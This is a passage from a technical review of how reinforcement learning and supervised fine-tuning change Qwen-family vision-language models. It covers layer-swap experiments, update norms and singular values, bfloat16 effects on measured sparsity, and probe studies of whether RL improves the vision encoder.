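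Still, the map is somewhat useful for predicting where fine-tuning helps most. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on spatial questions with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. When they added the matrices only to those twelve layers, accuracy on CV-Bench's counting questions rose from 68.0% to 72.6%. With about as many trainable parameters in the other layers, it rose only to 69.0%. Because this was supervised training, the result doesn't show whether the same layers would matter most in reinforcement learning.

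### What a swap can miss

Shi and colleagues swap the visual tokens while the model is generating its answer. By then, the question tokens have already taken in information from the original image, and the swap doesn't change them. If those tokens contain the answer, the swap has no effect on the output, even though the model used the image.

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers. They copied hidden states from one run into the other, either at the image tokens or at the question tokens. For questions about how two objects are placed relative to each other, copying the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but had no effect after the middle of the network, because the information had moved to the question tokens. For recognition, the information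 stayed in the image tokens, and the final position read it from there. When swapping image tokens has no effect in late layers, the model may therefore still be using visual information that has already moved to other tokens.

The route also depends on the type of image. Salazar and colleagues asked a model where a single object was, giving it question tokens from one image and image tokens from another. All of its answers followed the image tokens when the images showed simple coloured shapes, but 90% followed the question tokens when the images were photographs. The grounding test used for the map shows objects on clean backgrounds, so its peak at layer 18 may not hold for photographs.

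Removing part of a model can also give a misleading picture of what that part does. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the final position from attending to the image tokens, accuracy on every task changed by less than four points. Recognition normally uses that route, but the model could get the information from the question tokens instead. Similarly, skipping a layer that the intact model relies on may have little effect because other layers compensate.

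A peak in the change rate shows where the model reads information from the visual tokens, but that information may have been in the tokens for many layers. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, replaced the image tokens at a late layer with those of the same image from an earlier layer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote almost the same captions, however far apart the layers were. When they did the same with text tokens, the captions changed more as the gap grew. Layer 22 may therefore be where the model retrieves a word that earlier layers had already recognized, although captions are a weak test of this because they seldom depend on small text in the image.

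Ghosh and colleagues also found that the layer at which a model stops needing the image tokens depends on the length of the answer. Models could often pick a multiple-choice option after losing the image tokens at a fairly early layer, but they needed them until much later to write captions. A map made with short answers may therefore understate how much the late layers use the image when an RL-trained model writes a long solution.

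### The division into thirds

Li and colleagues divide the backbone into layers 0–9, 10–18 and 19–27 to split its depth into nearly equal parts, and they say these boundaries are not precise. Grounding peaks at layer 18, the last mid layer, so moving the boundary one layer earlier would classify grounding as a late ability.

Other researchers divide the layers differently. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels layers 0 to 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B "perceptual" and treats layers 18 to 23 as a "reasoning stage", partly because a probe distinguished tasks best at layer 21. That model has 36 layers, so its "reasoning stage" lies in the middle third.

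The choice of boundaries also matters in Li and colleagues' freezing experiment, which used the smaller 3B model. They publish no map of that model's 36 layers, but dividing them into equal thirds would make layers 24 to 35 the late region. When Shi and colleagues removed the visual tokens from the last eight layers, the 3B model's score on TextVQA fell from 77.8 to 22.0, while its score for object presence barely changed. Freezing the late third therefore keeps training from changing layers the model needs for reading text, as well as any it uses for reasoning.

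## Comparing the weights before and after training

Two checkpoints of one model contain corresponding weight matrices, so a researcher can subtract the earlier from the later to see how much each layer changed. Each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's backbone has seven large weight matrices: four for attention (query, key, value and output) and three for the feed-forward part. Comparing two checkpoints therefore takes 196 subtractions. Each gives an update ΔW, which researchers usually describe by its size, concentration and sparsity.

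### Size, concentration and sparsity

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²)

The norm for a whole layer is the square root of the sum of the squared norms of its seven matrices. It depends on the number of weights. If all n weights move by the same amount ε, the norm is ε√n, so a matrix with four times as many weights has twice the norm even though no single weight moved further. Backbone layers can still be compared with each other because they all have the same dimensions, but the difference in size distorts comparisons between the backbone and the much narrower vision encoder. A common correction is to divide by the norm of the original matrix W.

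Concentration comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is one direction of change. If the layer's input has a component along v₁, the update adds a multiple of u₁ to the output, and the singular value σ₁ sets how large that multiple is. The pieces run from the largest singular value to the smallest. Their squares add up to the squared norm, which researchers call the energy of the update, so one can count how many directions hold 95% of it:

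k₉₅ = the smallest k for which σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 ‖ΔW‖²

Sparsity is the share of weights that did not change at all.

Three updates to a two-by-two matrix show how the measures can give different results. Here diag(3, 4) is the matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Update | Norm | Singular values | Directions holding 95% of the energy | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
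| diag(3, 4) | 5 | 4 and 3 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| diag(5, 0) | 5 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 2.5 in all four places | 5 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 0 of 4 |

All three updates have the same size. In diag(3, 4), the larger singular value holds only 16/25, or 64%, of the energy, so it takes both directions to reach 95%. The last update changes every weight but has only one direction, while diag(3, 4) changes only half the weights and has two. A sparse update can therefore be spread over more directions than a dense one.

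### What the number format hides

Measured sparsity depends heavily on how the checkpoint stores its numbers. Reinforcement learning software commonly uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0, the result rounds back to 1.0 and the weight appears unchanged. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are only 0.0000076 apart, so the format can record much smaller changes there.

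Those small changes can then disappear in the analysis. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, a common default. If a weight near 0.001 moves to the next value that bfloat16 allows, it has really changed, but the change of 0.0000076 falls below the tolerance. An appendix to their paper gives the sparsity of the same checkpoints at stricter tolerances, and for some models the difference is large:

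| Model after training | Method | Unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00000001 | Unchanged at a tolerance of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | SimPO | 59.4% | 89.1% |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |

SimPO, like DPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. KTO trains on single answers labelled good or bad. PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO. The Eurus model has the highest sparsity of the five at the loose tolerance but not at the strict one, so the choice of tolerance can change which model looks sparsest.

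Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use a relative tolerance instead, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so this test is equivalent to checking for exact equality.

Even in an exact comparison, a weight can look unchanged because its updates were too small for the number format to register. Suppose training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1.0 ten times. If the software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights during training, the weight reaches 1.01, which the bfloat16 checkpoint stores as 1.0078. If it keeps the weights only in bfloat16, each step is rounded away and the weight stays at 1.0.

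### Sparse updates in text models

Researchers developed these comparisons on text-only models. Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, covering ten models and seven training methods, and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. After SFT, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. In the two models they examined layer by layer, the changes were spread evenly through the network, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

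With their stricter comparison, Zhu and colleagues still found that reinforcement learning left more of the weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36% to 92% against 0.6% to 18.8%. But they doubt Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that the unchanged weights received no learning signal. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which suggests that many of the updates had been too small to store.

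SFT can also produce sparse updates. Mukherjee and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers that the model itself had written, and 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. The model's familiarity with the training data seems to matter more than the choice of method. A cold-start stage that trains on another model's answers would then probably produce a dense update, whether or not it taught the model anything about images.

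Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new models did slightly better than the originals, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 on the tests for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps. In the DPO experiment, 94.0% of the weights ended up equal to those from full training. This figure includes the frozen weights, which were bound to match because full training hadn't changed them either. If about 81% of the weights were frozen, as the released DPO model would suggest, then roughly two-thirds of the weights that were free to move ended up with the same values.

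Different training runs also tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and several variants of reinforcement learning. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the matrices of layer 13, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, where chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. The changed weights formed visible stripes, mostly along the rows of the query, key and value matrices.

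Zhu and colleagues attribute this overlap between runs to the structure of the pretrained model, which they say steers small updates away from the weights that matter most to its existing behaviour. To test this, they rotated the weights in one layer without changing the layer's output. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an unrotated run fell to chance in that layer and stayed high in the others. The result fits their explanation, but the number format could also contribute. Small changes are less likely to be rounded away when the weight itself is small, the updates did fall on small weights more often than chance would predict, and a rotation changes which weights are small.

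Zhu and colleagues also tested whether knowing the location of the changes is useful. They identified the half of the weights that contribute most to the original matrices' largest singular directions, which reinforcement learning tends to avoid. Training only that half gave an average score of 53.8% on four mathematics tests, training only the other half gave 55.4%, and training all the weights gave 57.4%. The order was the same after longer training. The gap between the halves is small, but its direction is what we would expect from the weight comparison.

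Two training runs can change the same weights in unrelated, or orthogonal, directions. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) change the same two weights, but they are orthogonal because their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two models trained with reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal at almost every layer.

The text studies also disagree on which layers change most. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were spread evenly, while *Sparsity Curse* found most of them in the intermediate layers of 7B models. Both results are for the number of weights that changed, which may not match the size of the changes. For example, if a fifth of the weights change in every layer but those in the middle layers move twice as far, sparsity is even across layers but the norm of the change still peaks in the middle.

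### One dominant direction in a full-rank update

An update can be nearly full rank and still be concentrated in one direction, because rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. The finding that reinforcement learning's updates are nearly full rank is therefore compatible with some later studies, which find that a single direction accounts for most of what the training achieves. For example, a 100-by-100 update with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 0.1 has rank 100, but its first direction holds 100/100.99, or 99%, of the energy, so k₉₅ is 1. Rounding alone can make an update full rank by scattering small errors across the matrix. k₉₅ or the full list of singular values is therefore a better measure of concentration than rank.

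*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test that keeps only the largest singular direction of each update, scales it up to the norm of the whole update, and adds it to the original model. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), earlier work found that a model built this way reasons about as well as the fully trained one. Because of the scaling, success shows that the direction is useful, but not that it contains most of the update. For example, if the first direction holds 25% of the energy, its norm is half that of the whole update, and the procedure doubles it.

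Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also describe "rank-1" updates in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, but they use the term differently. They trained three Qwen text models with GRPO on mathematics and saved a checkpoint after each of 500 steps. For each weight matrix, they flattened the total change since the start of training at each step into a row, stacked the rows into a new matrix and decomposed it. The first direction of this decomposition is a pattern of change across the whole weight matrix, and that pattern can itself be full rank.

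Suppose the update to a layer's weights after t steps is t × diag(1, 1). Flattened into rows, the first three updates are (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 0, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0, 3). These are all multiples of one row, so stacking them gives a matrix of rank 1, although each update is itself a matrix of rank 2. A rank-1 trajectory means that training kept moving the weights in the same direction, but the layer can still have changed along several directions of its input.

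Wei and colleagues found that, in most matrices, the distance travelled along the main pattern grew almost linearly with the number of training steps. They could therefore estimate the final model from the first 15% to 20% of training. On the MATH benchmark, the three estimated models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4%, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% for the fully trained models. Extrapolating too far gave poor results. When they extrapolated from the first 50 steps to step 1,000, the largest model scored 22.7%, compared with 73.9% before training.

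If vision-language models behave similarly, a checkpoint from halfway through training would show much the same pattern with smaller changes, so the exact stopping point would matter little for locating them. This would need checking, because Wei and colleagues tested only text models, and only on mathematics.

None of these measures shows whether a part of an update is useful. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) tested this by splitting the updates of text models into parts. One part only strengthens or weakens singular directions already in the original matrix. The researchers removed this part from the updates of 25 training stages, each of which had raised the average on five mathematics tests by at least one point. In 24 cases the average stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's, though a drop of that size would more than cancel the gain from a stage that added only a point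 or two. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a far larger one, lost 20.3 points and tended to keep reconsidering its work without giving an answer.

### What moved in Qwen2.5-VL

Li and colleagues used the norm and the singular values to compare the weights before and after training in the three vision-language recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. They found that most of the update energy was in the mid layers (10 to 18) for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Their map of the base model shows that these layers are among those that handle counting and grounding, but a large update there doesn't show that either ability improved.

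SFT and reinforcement learning differ more in how concentrated their weight changes are. For each layer, Li and colleagues divide the singular values by the largest one and plot the natural logarithms. Singular values of 10, 5 and 2.5 become 0, −0.7 and −1.4, while 10, 1 and 0.1 become 0, −2.3 and −4.6. The second curve falls more steeply because more of its energy is in the first direction. In the mid and late layers, the curves for reinforcement learning fall more steeply than those for SFT in all three recipes.

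Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes its refinements mainly in the mid and late layers. The norms support this only for the mid layers, where SFT is also most active. For the late layers, the evidence is the steeper curves, which don't measure the size of an update. An update to layer 25 could lie almost entirely along one direction and still be tiny. Knowing k₉₅ for each layer would help, since readers can't tell from the plots whether "a smaller number of dominant directions" means five or five hundred.

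Shorter training could also partly explain the steeper curves. MMR1 and OpenMMReasoner used far fewer examples for reinforcement learning than for SFT, and a shorter run may spread its changes over fewer directions whatever the method. One could check this by saving checkpoints during SFT and comparing the reinforcement learning update with an SFT update of the same size. If the curves still differed, training length would be a less likely explanation.

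Results from text models give some indirect support for a difference between the methods. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which reinforcement learning changed the singular values of the weight matrices W less than SFT did. Li and colleagues' curves, however, describe the update ΔW. An update concentrated in one direction can change the singular values of W a great deal, while one spread over many directions may hardly change them.

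### Which checkpoint to subtract

It is not entirely clear which earlier model Li and colleagues subtracted to get the reinforcement learning update. Their formula subtracts the base model from the trained model, and they define the base model as the one before SFT. Taken literally, their reinforcement learning update is A + B, where A is the SFT update and B is the change from the cold-start model to the RL model. Its squared norm is

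‖A + B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² + 2⟨A, B⟩

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is zero if the updates are orthogonal. In text models, Qi and colleagues found that the main part of the reinforcement learning update was nearly orthogonal to that of the SFT update before it. The difference in size can be enormous. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives average norms of 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for reinforcement learning in text models trained on single tasks. If two orthogonal updates of those sizes followed one another, their combined norm would be √(7.4² + 0.03²) = 7.40006, and the contribution of reinforcement learning would be invisible.

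Subtracting the wrong model can also point to the wrong layer. Suppose SFT moves layer 12 by 8 units and layer 22 by 4, and reinforcement learning then moves them by 0.1 and 0.3 in orthogonal directions:

| Layer | Change from cold-start to RL model | Change from base to RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 8.001 |
| 22 | 0.3 | 4.011 |

Reinforcement learning moved layer 22 three times as far as layer 12, but when the change is measured from the base model, layer 12 seems to have moved about twice as far as layer 22. If Li and colleagues subtracted the base model, their second measurement would largely repeat the first, which would help explain why both stages seem to move the mid layers most.

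xirui-li describes the scripts as comparing weight changes "between IN and RL phases", which could mean either subtraction. The singular values are better evidence. Adding a matrix B to a matrix A can't change any singular value of A by more than the largest singular value of B. If the reinforcement learning update was as small relative to the SFT update as it is in text models, the large singular values would be almost the same with or without it. The smallest ones could still shift visibly on a logarithmic plot, but adding a small, unrelated update would tend to raise them and flatten the curve. Li and colleagues report markedly steeper curves, so they probably subtracted the cold-start model, despite the formula in the paper.

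That inference depends on the reinforcement learning updates being small in these three recipes, which the paper doesn't establish. Anyone with the public checkpoints can measure their size by computing the weight changes from base to cold-start, from cold-start to RL, and from base to RL. According to xirui-li, the scripts cover the vision encoder and projector as well as the backbone, so the same calculation would show how much each changed in each stage.

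## Testing whether the vision encoder or the language backbone changed

A weight comparison can show how much the vision encoder changed during reinforcement learning, but not whether it now extracts more from an image. To test that, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a given fact from the model's hidden states, and compare its accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. Zhang et al. and Song et al. disagree about whether reinforcement learning improves the encoder, and their disagreement is based mainly on probe results.

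### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether the encoder's output contains the number of holes in a picture of a grid. The procedure is:

1. Collect pictures with known numbers of holes and set some aside for testing.
2. Run every picture through the model and save the hidden states at the chosen point.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the number of holes from the saved states, leaving the model's own weights alone.
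4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the test pictures.
5. Repeat with a new classifier for each point in the model and each checkpoint.

If pictures with zero to eight holes are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 11%. A probe that reaches 70% shows that the hidden states contain information about the number of holes, but the model may not use it. For example, a hidden state could consist of two numbers, a and b, where a is the number of holes and the model computes its answer from b alone. A probe could then read a perfectly, even though changing a would never change the answer.

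A low score is ambiguous too. The information may be missing, or it may be present in a form that the probe can't learn to decode from its training examples.

### Probes at eleven checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO in four environments. In FrozenLake, the model crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. In EzPoints, it combines two cards to make 12. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and in Navigation, it searches simulated rooms for objects. Each run lasted 150 steps, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each task. The model was rewarded for completing the task, with small adjustments for things like format, but never for describing the image. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, from 1.6% to 81.3% in EzPoints and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

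The model then answered simple questions about still images: how many holes or boxes there were, which number was on a circled card, or which object was straight ahead. Accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points, so the model had learned more than which moves to make.

To find out where this gain came from, they trained probes on the same questions at the encoder's output, at layer 17 of the 36-layer backbone and at its last layer, 35. Each probe was a two-layer network with 512 hidden units. They did this for the untrained model and for ten checkpoints spread over the run, and repeated the FrozenLake experiment with Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives probe accuracy in percent:

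| Model and environment | Encoder output | Layer 17 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, FrozenLake | 65.6 to 68.9, no trend | 80.6 → 91.7 | 80.6 → 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Sokoban | 20.7 to 23.6, no trend | 47.9 → 63.6 | 46.4 → 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, FrozenLake | 70.6 to 74.4, no trend | 78.9 → 85.0 | 88.9 → 91.7 |

Most of the gain in the smaller model's backbone came within the first three checkpoints. Qwen3-VL-4B's own answers to the hole question also improved, from 42.2% to 51.9%.

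The test sets are small, with 180 images in FrozenLake and 140 in Sokoban, because only a fifth of the images were used for testing. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the probe got 20 more images right in FrozenLake (11.1 points) and 22 more in Sokoban (15.7 points). Both gains are probably real, since their standard errors are about 3.6 and 5.9 points if we treat the scores as independent samples. The 5-point gain at layer 35 in FrozenLake is only nine images and could be chance. Qwen3-VL-4B's gain at layer 17 is 11 images, which would be weak evidence alone, but the score climbs fairly steadily over the ten checkpoints.

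The flat encoder scores are just as uncertain. A 2-point improvement would amount to fewer than four images in the FrozenLake test, which is less than the variation between checkpoints. The experiment makes a large improvement in the encoder unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

The probes also don't locate the backbone's change very precisely. A rise at layer 17 could begin anywhere from the projector through layer 17, which is half the backbone. A probe after every layer would narrow this down. In Qwen3-VL, an improvement could also reach layer 17 through the features the backbone takes from earlier encoder layers, without appearing at the encoder's final output.

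EzPoints provides the clearest evidence that seeing was not the main obstacle. The encoder probe read the card correctly in 97.8% to 100% of test images throughout training, whereas the untrained model answered correctly only 82.2% of the time. The gap is much wider in FrozenLake, where the untrained model gave the right number of holes for 28.9% of images, although a probe on its last layer could read the number for 80.6%. Some of that gap may exist because the probe was trained on 720 labelled images to recognise what counts as a hole, and the untrained model was not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly helped the backbone use what the encoder already provided, partly by increasing attention to the image.

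### Why the backbone probe starts ahead

Even before training, the layer 17 probe beats the encoder probe by at least 11 points in FrozenLake and 24 in Sokoban. At first sight this is odd. The question doesn't reveal the number of boxes, and in Qwen2.5-VL the image reaches the backbone only through the encoder. Whatever layer 17 contains about the number of boxes must therefore have been in the encoder's output:

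information about the count at layer 17 ≤ information about the count in the encoder's output

In Sokoban, the encoder probe does slightly worse than the untrained model, which answers 25.0% of the questions correctly using the same encoder output. The probe must therefore be missing information that the encoder output contains.

One possible reason is averaging. The encoder produces a vector for every patch, but a simple probe needs a single input of fixed size, so researchers often average the vectors. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they combined them. Averaging can remove the information needed to count. Suppose two numbers describe each patch, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean a hole while (0, 0) and (1, 1) mean ice. A picture made of the patches (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two holes, and one made of (0, 0) and (1, 1) has none, but both average to (0.5, 0.5). A probe given only the average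 can't tell the two pictures apart, but the backbone can because it processes the patches separately before combining them.

The backbone may also have an advantage because it receives the question. If the probe reads a position after the question, the activations there may already encode the facts needed to answer it. The encoder receives only the image, so its output is the same whether the question is about boxes, walls or colours.

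For both reasons, the difference in height between the encoder and backbone curves is weak evidence of which part is better at vision. Comparing each curve with its own starting point is more informative. Even then, training could make the patch vectors easier for the backbone to use without changing what a probe can read from them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stable accuracy doesn't rule out a change in the encoder's features.

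*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) has a better-matched design. It averages the vectors of the image patches or visual tokens in both the encoder and the language backbone, then fits the same kind of linear classifier to each, using 50 training images per class. Visual tokens usually come before the question, and attention reaches only earlier positions, so their states can't depend on the question. The study's encoder scores come from before multimodal training, but one could use the same method on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

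### Was the encoder trainable?

A frozen encoder would give flat probe scores whatever reinforcement learning did to the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they froze theirs, but it was probably trainable unless they or their frameworks changed a default setting. They used VAGEN and verl-agent, which are both built on the verl library, as *VAGEN* (2025) confirms for the first. The July 2026 edition of verl's settings guide, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, lists the option to freeze the encoder as off by default.

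Song and colleagues surveyed seven public code repositories for training vision-language models with GRPO or PPO and found that four update the vision encoder and three freeze it, so other software can't settle the matter.

The small variations in the encoder scores don't show whether the encoder changed, either. A frozen encoder would produce the same features at every checkpoint, but probes usually start from random weights, so their accuracy could still differ by a few images. Subtracting the encoder's weights at the first checkpoint from those at the last would show definitively whether it changed. Even if the encoder was trainable, its weights may have changed very little, since the run had only 150 steps and a learning rate of 0.000001.

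The same problem affects the comparison with SFT. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment. Unlike GRPO, this did not improve its answers to the image questions. They describe the SFT as "full-parameter", but the software they used, LLaMA-Factory, freezes both the encoder and the projector by default, according to its list of settings, *Arguments*. They may therefore have compared GRPO on the whole model with SFT on the backbone alone. The SFT learning rate was also ten times that of GRPO. Since they report probe results only for GRPO, the comparison doesn't show which part of the model caused the difference in results.

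### Testing the encoder on its own

Song and colleagues removed the encoder after training and tested it separately, which avoids the question of what the backbone does with the image. For their main experiments, they built vision-language models from existing image encoders, mostly from the SigLIP2 family, and Qwen2.5 language models. They first trained all the weights of each model on 3.2 million examples with images. Then they trained one copy with DPO on 20,000 pairs of answers and another with SFT on only the preferred answers, with the encoder trainable in both.

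They tested the resulting encoders with two probes. The first was a linear classifier that names the object in a photograph. For this probe, they used a random subset of 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The second was a two-layer network that labels each patch of a photograph with the type of thing it shows (segmentation).

DPO gave better results than SFT on both ImageNet classification and segmentation. With one of the SigLIP2 encoders, ImageNet accuracy was 50.5% after DPO and 48.5% after SFT. With CLIP, an older encoder, DPO scored 1.1 points higher than SFT on segmentation. Language model size mattered more than the choice of method. An encoder trained with DPO alongside a 7B language model scored 4.4 points higher on ImageNet than one trained alongside a 0.5B model. Song and colleagues suggest that larger language models give the encoder more informative gradients.

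They also compared GRPO with SFT, training Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with each. The GRPO encoder scored 53.9% on ImageNet and 35.5% on segmentation, compared with 52.0% and 33.7% for the SFT encoder. The FrozenLake probe would be unable to detect gaps of about this size (1.9 and 1.8 points).

All of these results compare one trained encoder with another, so they don't show whether either is better than the encoder both runs started from.

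The closest thing to that comparison is a test of how useful the encoders are to a new language model. Song and colleagues froze each encoder, attached it to a fresh Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained the new combination. Its average score on 16 benchmarks was 52.4 with the original SigLIP2 encoder, 54.6 with the SFT encoder and 55.6 with the DPO encoder. But "original" here means before any multimodal training, so the DPO encoder's gain has two parts:

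DPO − original = (after shared training − original) + (DPO − after shared training)

Here "shared training" is the stage with 3.2 million examples. The encoder's score after that stage is the one we need, and it is missing. Several values would fit the published results:

| Assumed score after shared training | Effect of SFT | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 54.0 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| 55.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
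| 56.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

In the first case both methods improve the encoder, in the second only DPO does, and in the third both damage it.

Even the comparison with the original encoder is uncertain because of the projector. According to the appendix, Song and colleagues kept the first layer of the trained projector when they attached a trained encoder to the new language model, because this gave the best results. The original encoder had no such layer, so some of the gain may come from the projector. They also list a result for the DPO encoder without any of its trained projector. Its average is 52.4, the same as the original encoder's, and its four category scores are the original encoder's scores in a different order. This is most likely the original encoder's result, mislabeled. If the label is right, the DPO encoder brought no gain on its own.

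Varying the amount of training data gives better evidence that DPO improves the encoder. The encoder's ImageNet accuracy rose with more DPO examples but not with more SFT examples. This rise suggests that the starting encoder, which corresponds to zero examples, would score lower than the DPO encoder. But accuracy could have fallen at first and then recovered, and measuring the starting encoder would be an easy way to check.

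### Does reinforcement learning improve the encoder or only damage it less?

The two groups' results are compatible if SFT damages the encoder and reinforcement learning leaves it roughly as it was. Zhang and colleagues find no consistent change when they compare the RL model's encoder with its starting point, while Song and colleagues find that it has an advantage over an SFT encoder. Both findings would hold if, for example, the starting and RL encoders scored 54 on some test and the SFT encoder scored 52.

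*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares the vision encoders of Qwen2-VL models fine-tuned on a spatial reasoning task with SFT and with GRPO. The researchers isolated the encoders and retrained with them. Even after retraining, the SFT encoder did worse than the pretrained one, while the GRPO encoder did about as well. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-VL on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GRPO caused little forgetting of other abilities, while forgetting under SFT depended heavily on the learning rate and the length of training.

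That dependence matters for the dispute, since a poor learning rate alone may make an SFT encoder look damaged. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that SFT can teach language models new abilities while preserving old ones if the settings are chosen for both purposes. Song and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for SFT than for DPO. They tested how the learning rate affects whole models' benchmark scores, but not how it affects the detached encoders.

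Supervised multimodal training can make an encoder's features harder to read, but it doesn't always. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained linear probes to identify objects and their typical colours from grayscale images, using encoders from before and after they became part of a vision-language model. Accuracy fell in Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, two models with CLIP encoders, but hardly changed in PaliGemma, which has a SigLIP encoder.

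Training might also lower an encoder's probe score without making the encoder less useful, because its features could become harder for a linear classifier to use but easier for a language model. A test of whether an encoder improved should therefore measure both its probe score and how well a language model performs with it.

Evidence from whole models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning causes forgetting. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found that after a series of new tasks, SFT had weakened general abilities, while reinforcement learning had raised a general-knowledge score from 52.1% to 54.2%. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) used newer tasks that were less familiar to the model and found severe forgetting with reinforcement learning too, despite GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference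 model. Neither result shows whether the forgetting was in the encoder, but the second is a reason not to assume that GRPO always leaves the encoder intact.

For GRPO, current evidence better supports the explanation that it damages the encoder less than SFT does. Both studies that compared the encoder before and after GRPO found no clear improvement, although the encoder that Zhang and colleagues tested may have been frozen. The question is more open for DPO. A common explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less is that the model trains on its own recent answers. That applies to GRPO but not to DPO on a fixed dataset, so DPO's advantage over SFT may have a different cause. ImageNet accuracy also rises with more DPO data, which suggests a real improvement.

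A cheap experiment could settle much of this. The GRPO and SFT encoders in Song and colleagues' comparison both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is public. Someone could run the same ImageNet probe on its encoder before either kind of training, with the same images and settings:

| ImageNet score of the starting encoder | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Below 52.0% | Both methods improved the encoder, GRPO more |
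| Between 52.0% and 53.9% | GRPO improved it and SFT damaged it |
| Above 53.9% | Both methods damaged it, SFT more |

A score very close to either boundary would mean that one of the methods had little effect. The segmentation probe would be a second check.

A general conclusion would require a larger experiment. Researchers would train some copies of one checkpoint with SFT and others with GRPO on the same questions, with the encoder trainable in both, and repeat each run with several learning rates and random seeds. They would then test the starting encoder and all the trained ones on thousands of images, both with probes and by attaching each encoder to a new language model with a new projector. If GRPO's encoder beat the starting encoder on both tests, and SFT's best encoder did not, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning improves vision in a way that SFT doesn't.

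### Looking for changes that nobody thought to test

A probe can detect only the facts that a researcher trains it to detect. If reinforcement learning made the model better at judging which of two lines is longer, a probe for the number of holes would miss that improvement. Researchers can search for changes more broadly with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders.

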